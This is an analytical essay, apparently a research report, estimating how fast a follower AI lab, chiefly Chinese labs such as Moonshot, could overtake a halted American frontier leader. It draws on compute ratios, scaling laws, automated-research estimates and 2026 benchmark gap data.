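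AI labs mostly protect their methods by secrecy, so unpatented innovations are the better comparison, and unwritten know-how matters in both AI and manufacturing. But an AI lab can distil a rival's model by training its own on the outputs, which a manufacturer can't do with a rival's product. In 89 of 129 industries, managers thought that duplicating a major unpatented product would take one to three years, while the best Chinese labs have been matching American models within months. Following may therefore be cheaper in AI than in manufacturing. However, an AI lab has to catch up again with every new generation of models, while a manufacturer can stop after copying one product.

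### From a cost to a speed

A cost ratio gives a rough value for r, the own-research rate. Suppose following costs a fraction c of what leading costs, and the follower spends just enough to keep pace, which is c times the leader's budget. With nobody to follow, it has to pay the full cost of each step. If progress is proportional to spending, r equals c. If quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, r is the square root of c.

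| Evidence | Cost of following, as a share of leading | r if speed is proportional to spending | r under Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Mansfield, average product | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Levin and colleagues, major unpatented product | 0.51–0.75 | 0.51–0.75 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Levin and colleagues, typical unpatented product | 0.26–0.50 | 0.26–0.50 | 0.51–0.71 |
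| Denain and Wu, research compute per dollar of final runs | 0.42–0.78 | 0.42–0.78 | 0.65–0.88 |
| Denain and Wu, total research compute | 0.03–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.17–0.21 |

The last two rows describe the same two Chinese labs, but their cost ratios differ by a factor of more than ten. Comparing research compute per dollar of final runs captures what a follower saves on experiments but misses what it saves on the final runs themselves. Denain and Wu's shares imply that MiniMax and Zhipu AI each spent roughly $30 million on final runs in a year, while OpenAI spent about $480 million. Yet scaling01 estimates that Zhipu AI is improving slightly faster than OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. If a lab can keep pace with 4% of the leader's research compute, either it gets a lot of help or compute matters much less than most people in the industry believe.

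The comparison of total budgets probably makes followers look weaker than they are. OpenAI was paying for research on products that a smaller company doesn't need to build, and on ideas that might not help for years. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are also small by Chinese standards. Alibaba has far more money, and several Chinese labs that published their results would in effect be sharing a budget. The manufacturing studies have the opposite bias because they include factories and leave out failed projects. Most of this evidence is compatible with an own-research rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. At a rate of 0.2, a follower with a six-month lag and constant speeds would reach parity about 12 months after a halt, then need another 30 months to build a six-month margin. At 0.7, it would reach parity after about 7 months and need just under nine more to build the same margin.

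Cost and time can diverge in practice, as they did in the worked example. Mansfield's time ratio of 70% would give an r of 0.7, but it averages over companies that could hire more engineers when they were in a hurry. A lab short of chips has to run its experiments one after another, and even a lab with plenty of chips can lose a year to one bad run, as Meta did.

All of these conversions also assume that the follower would be as good at choosing among untested ideas as the leader was, though a lab that has mostly followed has had less practice at this. Epoch AI expects the labs with the most compute to find new methods at least as fast as the others, and notes that OpenAI and Google developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. But it thinks a shortage of compute pushes smaller labs to try risky ideas, which larger labs may avoid because a failed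 run costs them much more. DeepSeek developed its efficient designs while short of compute, but it still had American models to measure itself against.

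## Whether scaling or automated research can replace a leader

A follower that has caught up with the leader might not need much skill at choosing among untested ideas. It could keep its methods and train larger models, since AI has improved with scale for more than a decade. Or it could leave the choosing to AI, because once it has matched the leader's best model, it can put many copies of its own model to work on research. If either approach worked well enough, losing the leader would slow the follower much less than the inefficiency of unguided research suggests.

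### What scaling laws predict

The argument for scaling has three premises: performance rises predictably with training compute, a follower that has matched the leader already has a working recipe, and the follower can get the compute for larger runs.

Evidence for predictability comes from scaling laws, which researchers fit to small training runs. A common form is

L = E + k · C^−α.

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and C is the training compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, while k and α depend on the recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured α at 0.093 for small models of a current design. At that value, ten times the compute removes 19% of the loss above E. An earlier study with different data put α at 0.154, which would raise the reduction to 30%.

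Broad capability also rises fairly steadily with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the relationship between Epoch AI's index and the logarithm of compute as close to a straight line. A follower with nobody ahead could therefore estimate roughly how much capability a larger training run would add, though not which skills would improve.

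These forecasts apply only to the training recipe used in the small runs, and the fitted curve can be wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and others published scaling laws and advised labs to put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and others found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 result was wrong partly because the models tested were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute levels, a lab following the corrected advice could reach the same result with 3.7 times less compute. A follower working alone would have to discover such mistakes.

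Scaling laws also don't show which method to scale next. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models brought the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which no curve fitted to the older models would have shown. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a follower would have to work them out for itself. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. But he thinks Chinese labs, though expert at optimising existing frameworks, are short of "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

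A follower that relied on distillation to reach parity may not be able to advance further with the same recipe. If a lab fitted its scaling law to models trained on a stronger teacher's outputs, it could overestimate the performance of its first model trained without such a teacher.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Labs have needed less and less compute to reach a given result. A follower that only scaled up would soon fall short of the leader's former pace if that reduction came from a steady supply of new ideas, but it might do quite well if the reduction came mostly from training larger versions of a few good designs.

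An earlier estimate put the total compute saving between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. To find where the saving came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed components one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components had each saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together had saved less than a factor of ten. The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the network design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

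Extending these curves to 2023 training budgets gave a total saving of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the corrected balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which attributes 88% of the gain to the first two innovations. Most of the measured progress since 2017 would then have come from using more compute on a design that everyone already knew, which a follower could continue to do without a leader.

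The same result also makes the next such design harder to find. In a tiny training run of about 10¹⁶ operations, all the innovations since 2012 might cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute hinder both the discovery and the use of such ideas, and that some useful designs might even perform worse at small sizes.

The 88% figure is far from certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI notes that it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, partly because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct comparison in which researchers trained models using different combinations of recipes and text collections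 dating from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. But the runs were small, and careful text selection may matter less for large models. The researchers think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

If data is the main source of gains, a follower could improve without much larger training runs, but it would have to find or create better data. Selecting from the same web pages has limits, and no one is producing another body of text as large as the web.

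### The compute that scaling requires

Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that rate, a follower with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would need nine to eleven months before it could do a training run as large as the leader's last one. It might reach parity sooner with smaller, more efficient or distilled models, but to advance further by scaling alone, it would need larger runs each year.

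China may have enough chips for the next few steps in scaling. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, concluded that China could match training runs on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. It projected that a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued.

Those chips also have other uses. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. Meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of the Chinese labs' compute, according to eWeek. Speakers at the conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20%.

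A follower with plenty of compute can therefore use scaling to avoid some of the search for ideas. Chinese labs are shorter of chips than of researchers, so for them scaling would replace a shortage of ideas with a worse shortage of compute.

### AI researchers at parity

The argument from automated research starts from the fact that AI already does much of the work at frontier labs. A follower at parity would have AI researchers as good as the halted leader's, so its research would speed up. If the speedup were large enough, it would make up for losing the leader's guidance, and each better model would speed up work on the next.

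Automation has moved quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. But the work is not yet fully automated. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

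What the follower has at parity therefore depends on when the leader stops. If the leader halted now, a follower at parity would have very capable assistants but would still have to develop fully automatic researchers itself. If the leader halted just after automating research, a follower at parity would have those researchers too, provided it had also matched the leader in research skill. A model can match its rivals on most tasks and still be worse at planning experiments.

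AI researchers as good as the leader's wouldn't make the follower as fast as the leader had been, because the leader was already using them and had more chips to run them on. The follower could still have a huge number of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a day's work by a researcher takes about 500,000. If expert-level AI took as much compute to run as today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A lab with 3.5 times less compute would have nearly six million. With that many, a follower would be more likely to run short of chips for experiments than of researchers.

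### What a 1.9-fold advantage implies

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, because the American total is divided among more large users. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack thinks this advantage may make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which fits Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

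Inverting the figure implies that a Chinese lab at parity would advance at 1/1.9, or 0.53, of the American lab's pace and take a little over 11 months to gain a six-month margin. If it were six months behind at the halt and speeds stayed constant, it would first need about eight months to reach parity, so it would be six months ahead roughly 19 months after the halt. This is much slower than the simple overtaking forecast but faster than the estimates that treat Chinese labs as heavily dependent on American work.

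The calculation includes only compute. Like the estimates based on cost, it assumes that both labs choose experiments equally well. It also compares only two labs, although several Chinese labs could share what they learn. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is also uncertain. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at roughly seven to one, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares that imply 6.4 to one (77% of the world's compute for the United States and 12% for China).

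Parrack discusses pacing, which would let the leader keep using its advantage. At equal capability, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute. With 57%, it would have twice the Chinese lab's compute and move about 1.4 times as fast. A halted lab doesn't get this benefit, although it could use the same chips to resume quickly.

The United States could also run more copies of its existing models than China could. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. A slightly better Chinese model would not immediately cancel that advantage.

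### How the compute gap could close

China could concentrate its chips in one project, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. If the leading American lab holds a sixth of American compute, it has 1.5 times China's total under Parrack's nine-to-one ratio. A fully pooled Chinese project would then gain a six-month margin in just over seven months. CSIS argues for this reason that national totals matter less than what one lab can use. Partial pooling seems more likely, though, because complete pooling would mean taking chips away from the customers who now use most of them and making different kinds of chip work together.

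Export controls could also fail, as in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028. In late 2025 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, although the Chinese government reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases. If a Chinese lab obtained as much compute as the American leader had at the halt, then by Parrack's reasoning it would advance as fast as the leader had, and only differences in skill would slow it down.

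China's own factories are less likely to close the gap soon. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Its chips perform worse, more of them are defective, and it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use. The group expects China to keep relying partly on smuggled chips during those years.

Even without a breakthrough, a long halt gives the follower time to accumulate hardware. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A follower whose supply grew that fast would take a little over a year to reach the compute the leader had at the halt. If its speed rose with the square root of its compute, it could be six months ahead about 14 months after the halt, close to the simple forecast.

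This may exaggerate the benefit, because labs have so far needed rapidly growing resources just to keep progress steady. On that evidence, the follower's extra chips would mostly keep it from slowing down. The halted leader could also be buying chips. The AI Futures Project calls compute that accumulates unused during an international pause "dry tinder", because it could allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. If the leader built up a stockpile during a unilateral halt, the follower would have reason to expect any lead it gained to be short.

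### Whether the speedup would feed itself

A follower short of chips would benefit most if automated researchers could keep accelerating progress on a fixed supply. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much these researchers would have to help. Algorithmic efficiency and labs' research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each 1% gain in efficiency has taken about 1% more effort. Gaining one point on Epoch AI's index takes about 15% more efficiency, and so about 15% more effort. If each point also made research at least 15% more productive, progress could sustain itself without extra people or chips.

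Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. AI would then supply about three-fifths of the extra effort needed for steady progress, and the lab would have to find the rest elsewhere. A follower with fixed staff and compute would gradually slow down, even if its AI researchers were as good as any other lab's. But the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the figure has been rising.

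Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about what would happen after full automation. They use estimates of how much software progress comes from doubling research effort. Progress accelerates if the value is above 1, and the central estimates for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months. But for two of the three fields, the 90% range extends below 1. Compute was also growing rapidly in the years the estimates are based on, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs.

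Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, saw no clear acceleration in the index by August 2026, although Anthropic's own measurements suggested a faster trend. They think compute, data or diminishing returns could hold automated research to the current rate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow the acceleration without stopping it. If research did begin to accelerate itself, a follower's timetable would change mainly after parity, as in the example where its own research doubled every year.

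### Experiments that thinking may not replace

The automated-research argument depends heavily on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a lab swaps researchers for compute when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, each can largely replace the other, while at 0, adding researchers doesn't help without more compute.

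The main model's estimate was 2.58, which implies that millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. A second model, which counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each lab could run, gave an estimate of about zero. Neither result is strong, because both models use only 27 yearly observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption especially weakens the second result, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

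The difference is considerable for a follower that has reached parity. The table shows how many months it would need to gain a six-month margin. One column uses the square-root rule, and the other assumes that progress is proportional to the number of large experiments a lab can run.

| Leader's compute advantage at the halt | Square-root rule | Proportional to experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None, after export controls fail | 6 months | 6 months |
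| 1.5 times, if China pools its chips as in the example | 7 months | 9 months |
| 3.5 times, Parrack's estimate for single labs | 11 months | 21 months |
| 10 times, the low end of Lin's range | 19 months | 60 months |

Better thinking seems to make some experiments unnecessary. *TasteVal* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.0 as a researcher at three levels of reasoning effort. A fourth version had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The more the model thought, the larger the efficiency gains its research produced. Thinking also uses compute, so a follower would still have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

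More hardware does not always improve automated research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips for the same research projects, and the agent's average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The problem was poor experiment design. If that remained the main limit, a follower with equally good models would be at less of a disadvantage than its chip supply suggests. But the projects were small, so they don't show how an agent would choose between ideas whose results differ only at frontier scale.

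Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back automated research. The most important of these processes is the training run, which can take three months or more. With runs that long, a follower with enough chips for only one at a time would get at most four attempts a year, however many AI researchers it had. It could use the time better by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of retraining it, but it is unclear how much this would help.

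## Followers that came close to the frontier, and what they did next

Several labs have come within a few points of the frontier while the leader was still advancing. Chinese labs did so three times between November 2025 and October 2026, partly with methods they had invented, but never took first place. Among American labs, Anthropic and Google trailed and then took the lead, while xAI and Meta came close and then fell back.

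### Methods that Chinese labs invented

DeepSeek's best-known inventions concern attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. With standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation, and the model has to store data about every earlier token. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the stored data. Its later DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) reduces the computation by using a small learned component to pick out the earlier tokens that matter most.

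DeepSeek developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt the same problem several times and rewards each attempt according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. The usual alternative trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do, which takes more memory and compute.

Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the growing store of data with a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers W. For each token *i*, the model computes a key κᵢ, which works like a label, and a value vᵢ, the content to file under it. The model fades the old contents of the memory, looks up what they return for the new key, and adds a correction for the difference between that and the new value:

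Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁Dᵢ + βᵢ (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁Dᵢκᵢ) κᵢᵀ

Dᵢ holds the fading factors, and βᵢ sets the strength of the correction. An older design, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole memory by a single factor. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that KDA has a separate factor for each dimension of the key, so a model can keep some kinds of information while discarding others. A fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of a long text, so Kimi K3 uses KDA in only 69 of its 93 layers. The other 24 use MLA and can access the whole text, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

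Moonshot reports that K3's new design, together with better training and data recipes, made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor, Kimi K2, a figure that the hardware research firm SemiAnalysis traces to Moonshot's technical blog. K2 appeared in July 2025, so the gain took about a year. The industry gains roughly threefold per year, so on a logarithmic scale Moonshot moved at about 0.8 of the industry's pace. That is an upper limit on Moonshot's own progress, because K3 compresses parts of its network in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and KDA builds on Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024 that drew on the earlier Mamba.

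American developers have adopted some of the Chinese methods. Ai2, a non-profit lab in Seattle, based the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models on GRPO. KDA's influence is harder to establish. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron models are closer to Mamba, so these models draw on the same earlier work as KDA, but not on KDA itself. But researchers now test new designs against KDA, as in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). The leading closed labs rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how much those labs have borrowed.

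Chinese labs borrow from one another quickly. In its October update to K3, Moonshot replaced the model's 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, so each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones in those layers. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with several DeepSeek techniques. This borrowing wouldn't depend on an American leader.

Most of these inventions provide a known kind of ability with less compute. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group says Chinese labs found efficient forms of attention because they had less compute. American labs have a stronger record on new kinds of ability. In about five years of data, scaling01 sees one clear change in the trend, when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and a more debatable one in November 2025, when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 made agents much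 more useful. American labs started both, but two events are a small sample, and labs short of chips would naturally work on efficiency first. Greater efficiency would also help a lab advance past a halted leader, because it could get more capability from the same chips.

### The Kimi K3 episode

In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". About a week later, on 16 July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The company had roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

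Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its index, behind only Anthropic's Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office tasks whose materials are entirely private. Moonshot could not have trained on those tasks, so preparation for public tests cannot fully explain K3's high ranking. However, K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run on that test than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

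Estimates of the remaining gap ranged from weeks to months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it was approaching "a matter of weeks". Nathan Lambert put it at three to five months in Interconnects. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 in coding sessions. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

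On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching US models to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew this, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes him alongside researchers who called the accusations political or reckless. Xian's dates leave out an earlier period of access, which began when Fable 5 first appeared on 9 June. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as unavailable a week later. Even counting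 from 9 June, five weeks is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, so Fable's outputs could have helped only in the last stages of training. Xian also didn't address distillation from older American models, which Kratsios's wider accusation covered.

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone". China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities worth billions of dollars since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

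Lambert concluded from K3 that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" and that Chinese companies "can do more than just fast following". He also thought they got more from their money partly because catching up is cheaper. In his view, American labs put much of their effort into large steps forward, while Chinese labs concentrate on matching what others have already shown to be possible.

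Lambert's first conclusion is a reason to expect a high own-research rate, but his second is a reason to expect the same lab to slow down once it leads. He contrasts DeepSeek's R1, a quick response to a new kind of model, with K3, which came from improving familiar things: data, algorithms, design, tools and training tasks. A follower could keep improving those after the leader halts, and that alone might take it some way past the frozen level. Lambert thinks K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China soon takes the lead outright.

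### How the gap moved

Moonshot had also come close to the frontier before K3. In November 2025, its Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 points, second to GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon raised the top score to 73.

The weeks after K3 were similar. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, while the Chinese labs released only fast, cheap models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Quiet Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?") that people began to ask whether Chinese models were finished. By then the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one.

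Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and cut the gap to three points. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as K3 with further training. The model passed GPT-6 Astra on the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth.

By early December, K3.1 Pro was twelfth. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports that it was still the highest-ranked Chinese model, with 47 points, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 62 each for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

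| Date in 2026 | Index version | Leading US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| Late October | 4.3 | Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| Early December | 5.0 | Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

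### Why the gap widened

The most obvious explanation is that Artificial Analysis changed its tests. A change in the spring, from version 4.0 to 4.1, widened Kimi K2.6's gap behind GPT-5.5 from six points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Schock (2026) reports in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* that K3's own score fell from 57 in July to 44 in October, although Moonshot hadn't changed the model.

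The rise in the gap from three points to 18 can be split roughly between new tests and new models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro 46 to 47 points but puts it only 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. Those figures probably come from a ranking that included the new tests but not yet the newest American models. If so, the tests added eight or nine points to the gap and the new models added six or seven.

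A wider gap on harder tests may still be real. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added more realistic tasks, gave more weight to private ones to prevent gaming, and dropped a science exam on which models could no longer improve much. Science now makes up a quarter of the index, and K3 had been weak on hard mathematics. 祁 thinks the new tests show differences that the old ones did not. If so, part of December's gap already existed in July, when K3 seemed to be three points from the lead.

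The December ranking compares new American models with an older Chinese one, because the American labs released new flagship models after October and the Chinese labs did not. K3.1 Pro was not far behind when it was released. On a separate measure, the Progress Index, it reached a level that a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier.

Tighter access to American models could have slowed the Chinese labs. Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation, and OpenAI published its first report on its own countermeasures. But the effect would build up slowly. In the constant-speed model, a follower that starts six months behind with an own-research rate of 0.2 would be just over seven months behind after three months, even on the strong assumption that the defences halved everything it learned from the leader. K3.1 Pro appeared after the clampdown, and 佘 considers it a direct counterexample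 to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The evidence is weaker than that, because Moonshot could have used outputs it had collected earlier.

A shortage of compute can't by itself explain a sudden change, since Chinese labs also had far less compute than American ones while the gap was closing. The shortage may be getting worse, though. 祁 points out that training agents takes a great deal of compute because the model has to attempt long tasks repeatedly. K3 was also so popular that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time. EconoTimes reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to 2027, and that the interval between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 or more. An increase to 12 months would make Moonshot's newest model three months older on average, even if its research were as good as before. Ahmed (2026), in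 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible lag of up to nine months.

The last explanation is that American labs now use their own models to speed up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and thought AI was probably the main cause. (Parrack's 1.9 compares American with Chinese labs.) In the constant-speed model, such an acceleration barely lengthens the calendar lag of a follower with an own-research rate of 0.2, but it increases the distance from six months of the leader's former progress to nearly 13. A follower can therefore be many points behind while its lag in months is fairly ordinary.

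However, the timing doesn't fit well. If the acceleration began in October 2025, the gap should have grown through the first half of 2026, yet K3 came closer to the top in July than K2.6 had in April. 祁 concedes there isn't enough evidence of a lasting difference in research speed. The new tests and the timing of releases probably explain most of the widening up to December. Compute and automated research are better reasons to expect the gap to stay wide in 2027.

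### What Chinese lab leaders say about originating and following

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, leading Chinese researchers said their labs were good at following but lacked the means, and sometimes the habit, of going first. According to eWeek, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said OpenAI and others were putting massive amounts of compute into next-generation research, while Chinese labs had little left after serving customers for long-term research that might fail.

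Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, warned that the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. He was more hopeful about Chinese researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s. He argued that if they had a better environment for innovation and less pressure to keep delivering products, they could work on breakthroughs instead of small improvements.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in an interview with the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024. He said the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always be a follower if this did not change.

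These are informed opinions from people with reasons to ask for more chips and patience, and all of them came before K3. They still give reason to doubt that a Chinese lab would keep its pace once it was in front, at least at first. Lin's problem might even get worse, because a lab that overtook a halted leader would have the best model on the market and therefore more customer demand for the chips it needed for research. The extra revenue would help only if the lab could buy more chips.

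### American labs that changed places

A follower can take the lead from companies that are still advancing, as Anthropic did in 2026. At the end of 2025, its Opus 4.5 had 70 points on the index, against 73 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine. In April 2026, it was still three points behind OpenAI. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5 first. By mid-July its lead had shrunk from four points to one, but Anthropic was also first in October and December.

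Google shared first place at the end of 2025. By July 2026 Lambert ranked it seventh among the world's labs, behind two Chinese ones, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. Google became competitive again in October with Gemini 4 Argon, and by early December Gemini 4 Neon matched OpenAI's best model.

xAI did not keep its place. Its Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, until OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month. A year later, on 8 July 2026, it came out with Grok 4.5, which scored 54 and made xAI the fourth-best lab in Lambert's ranking. Meta came closer in October, when Le Fil IA's *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* (2026) counted only Anthropic and Meta models above K3.1 Pro. By December nearly all the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, likewise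 describes the frontier as largely a contest among those three.

Money does not explain which followers succeeded. Lambert notes that Google and Meta have the largest cash flows of any companies in history, and both trailed Moonshot in July. This counts against estimating a follower's speed from compute alone, as the figure of 0.53 derived from Parrack's numbers does. A Chinese lab might do better than expected from its chips, as Moonshot did, or worse, as Meta did.

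The American labs that took the lead had close rivals throughout. Anthropic was three points ahead in December but could still learn from what OpenAI and Google released. Although it had to choose its own direction in some areas, it could check its progress against theirs. A Chinese lab well past a halted frontier could compare itself only with other followers.

### What carries over to a halted frontier

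The Chinese labs' failure to take first place is weak evidence of what they would do after a halt. Even a lab whose own research was as good as Anthropic's would have stayed behind throughout 2026 if it had started six months later.

If the American labs had halted in mid-July, and their best public models had also been their best internal ones, K3 would have been three points short of the frozen level on the Artificial Analysis index. In October K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra, which was newer than any model K3 had been compared with, so it had probably passed July's leaders too. That suggests Moonshot closed the gap in about three months, though on an index that suits its models. It might have taken longer after a real halt, because it would not have had the several stronger models that the American labs released in the meantime to learn from.

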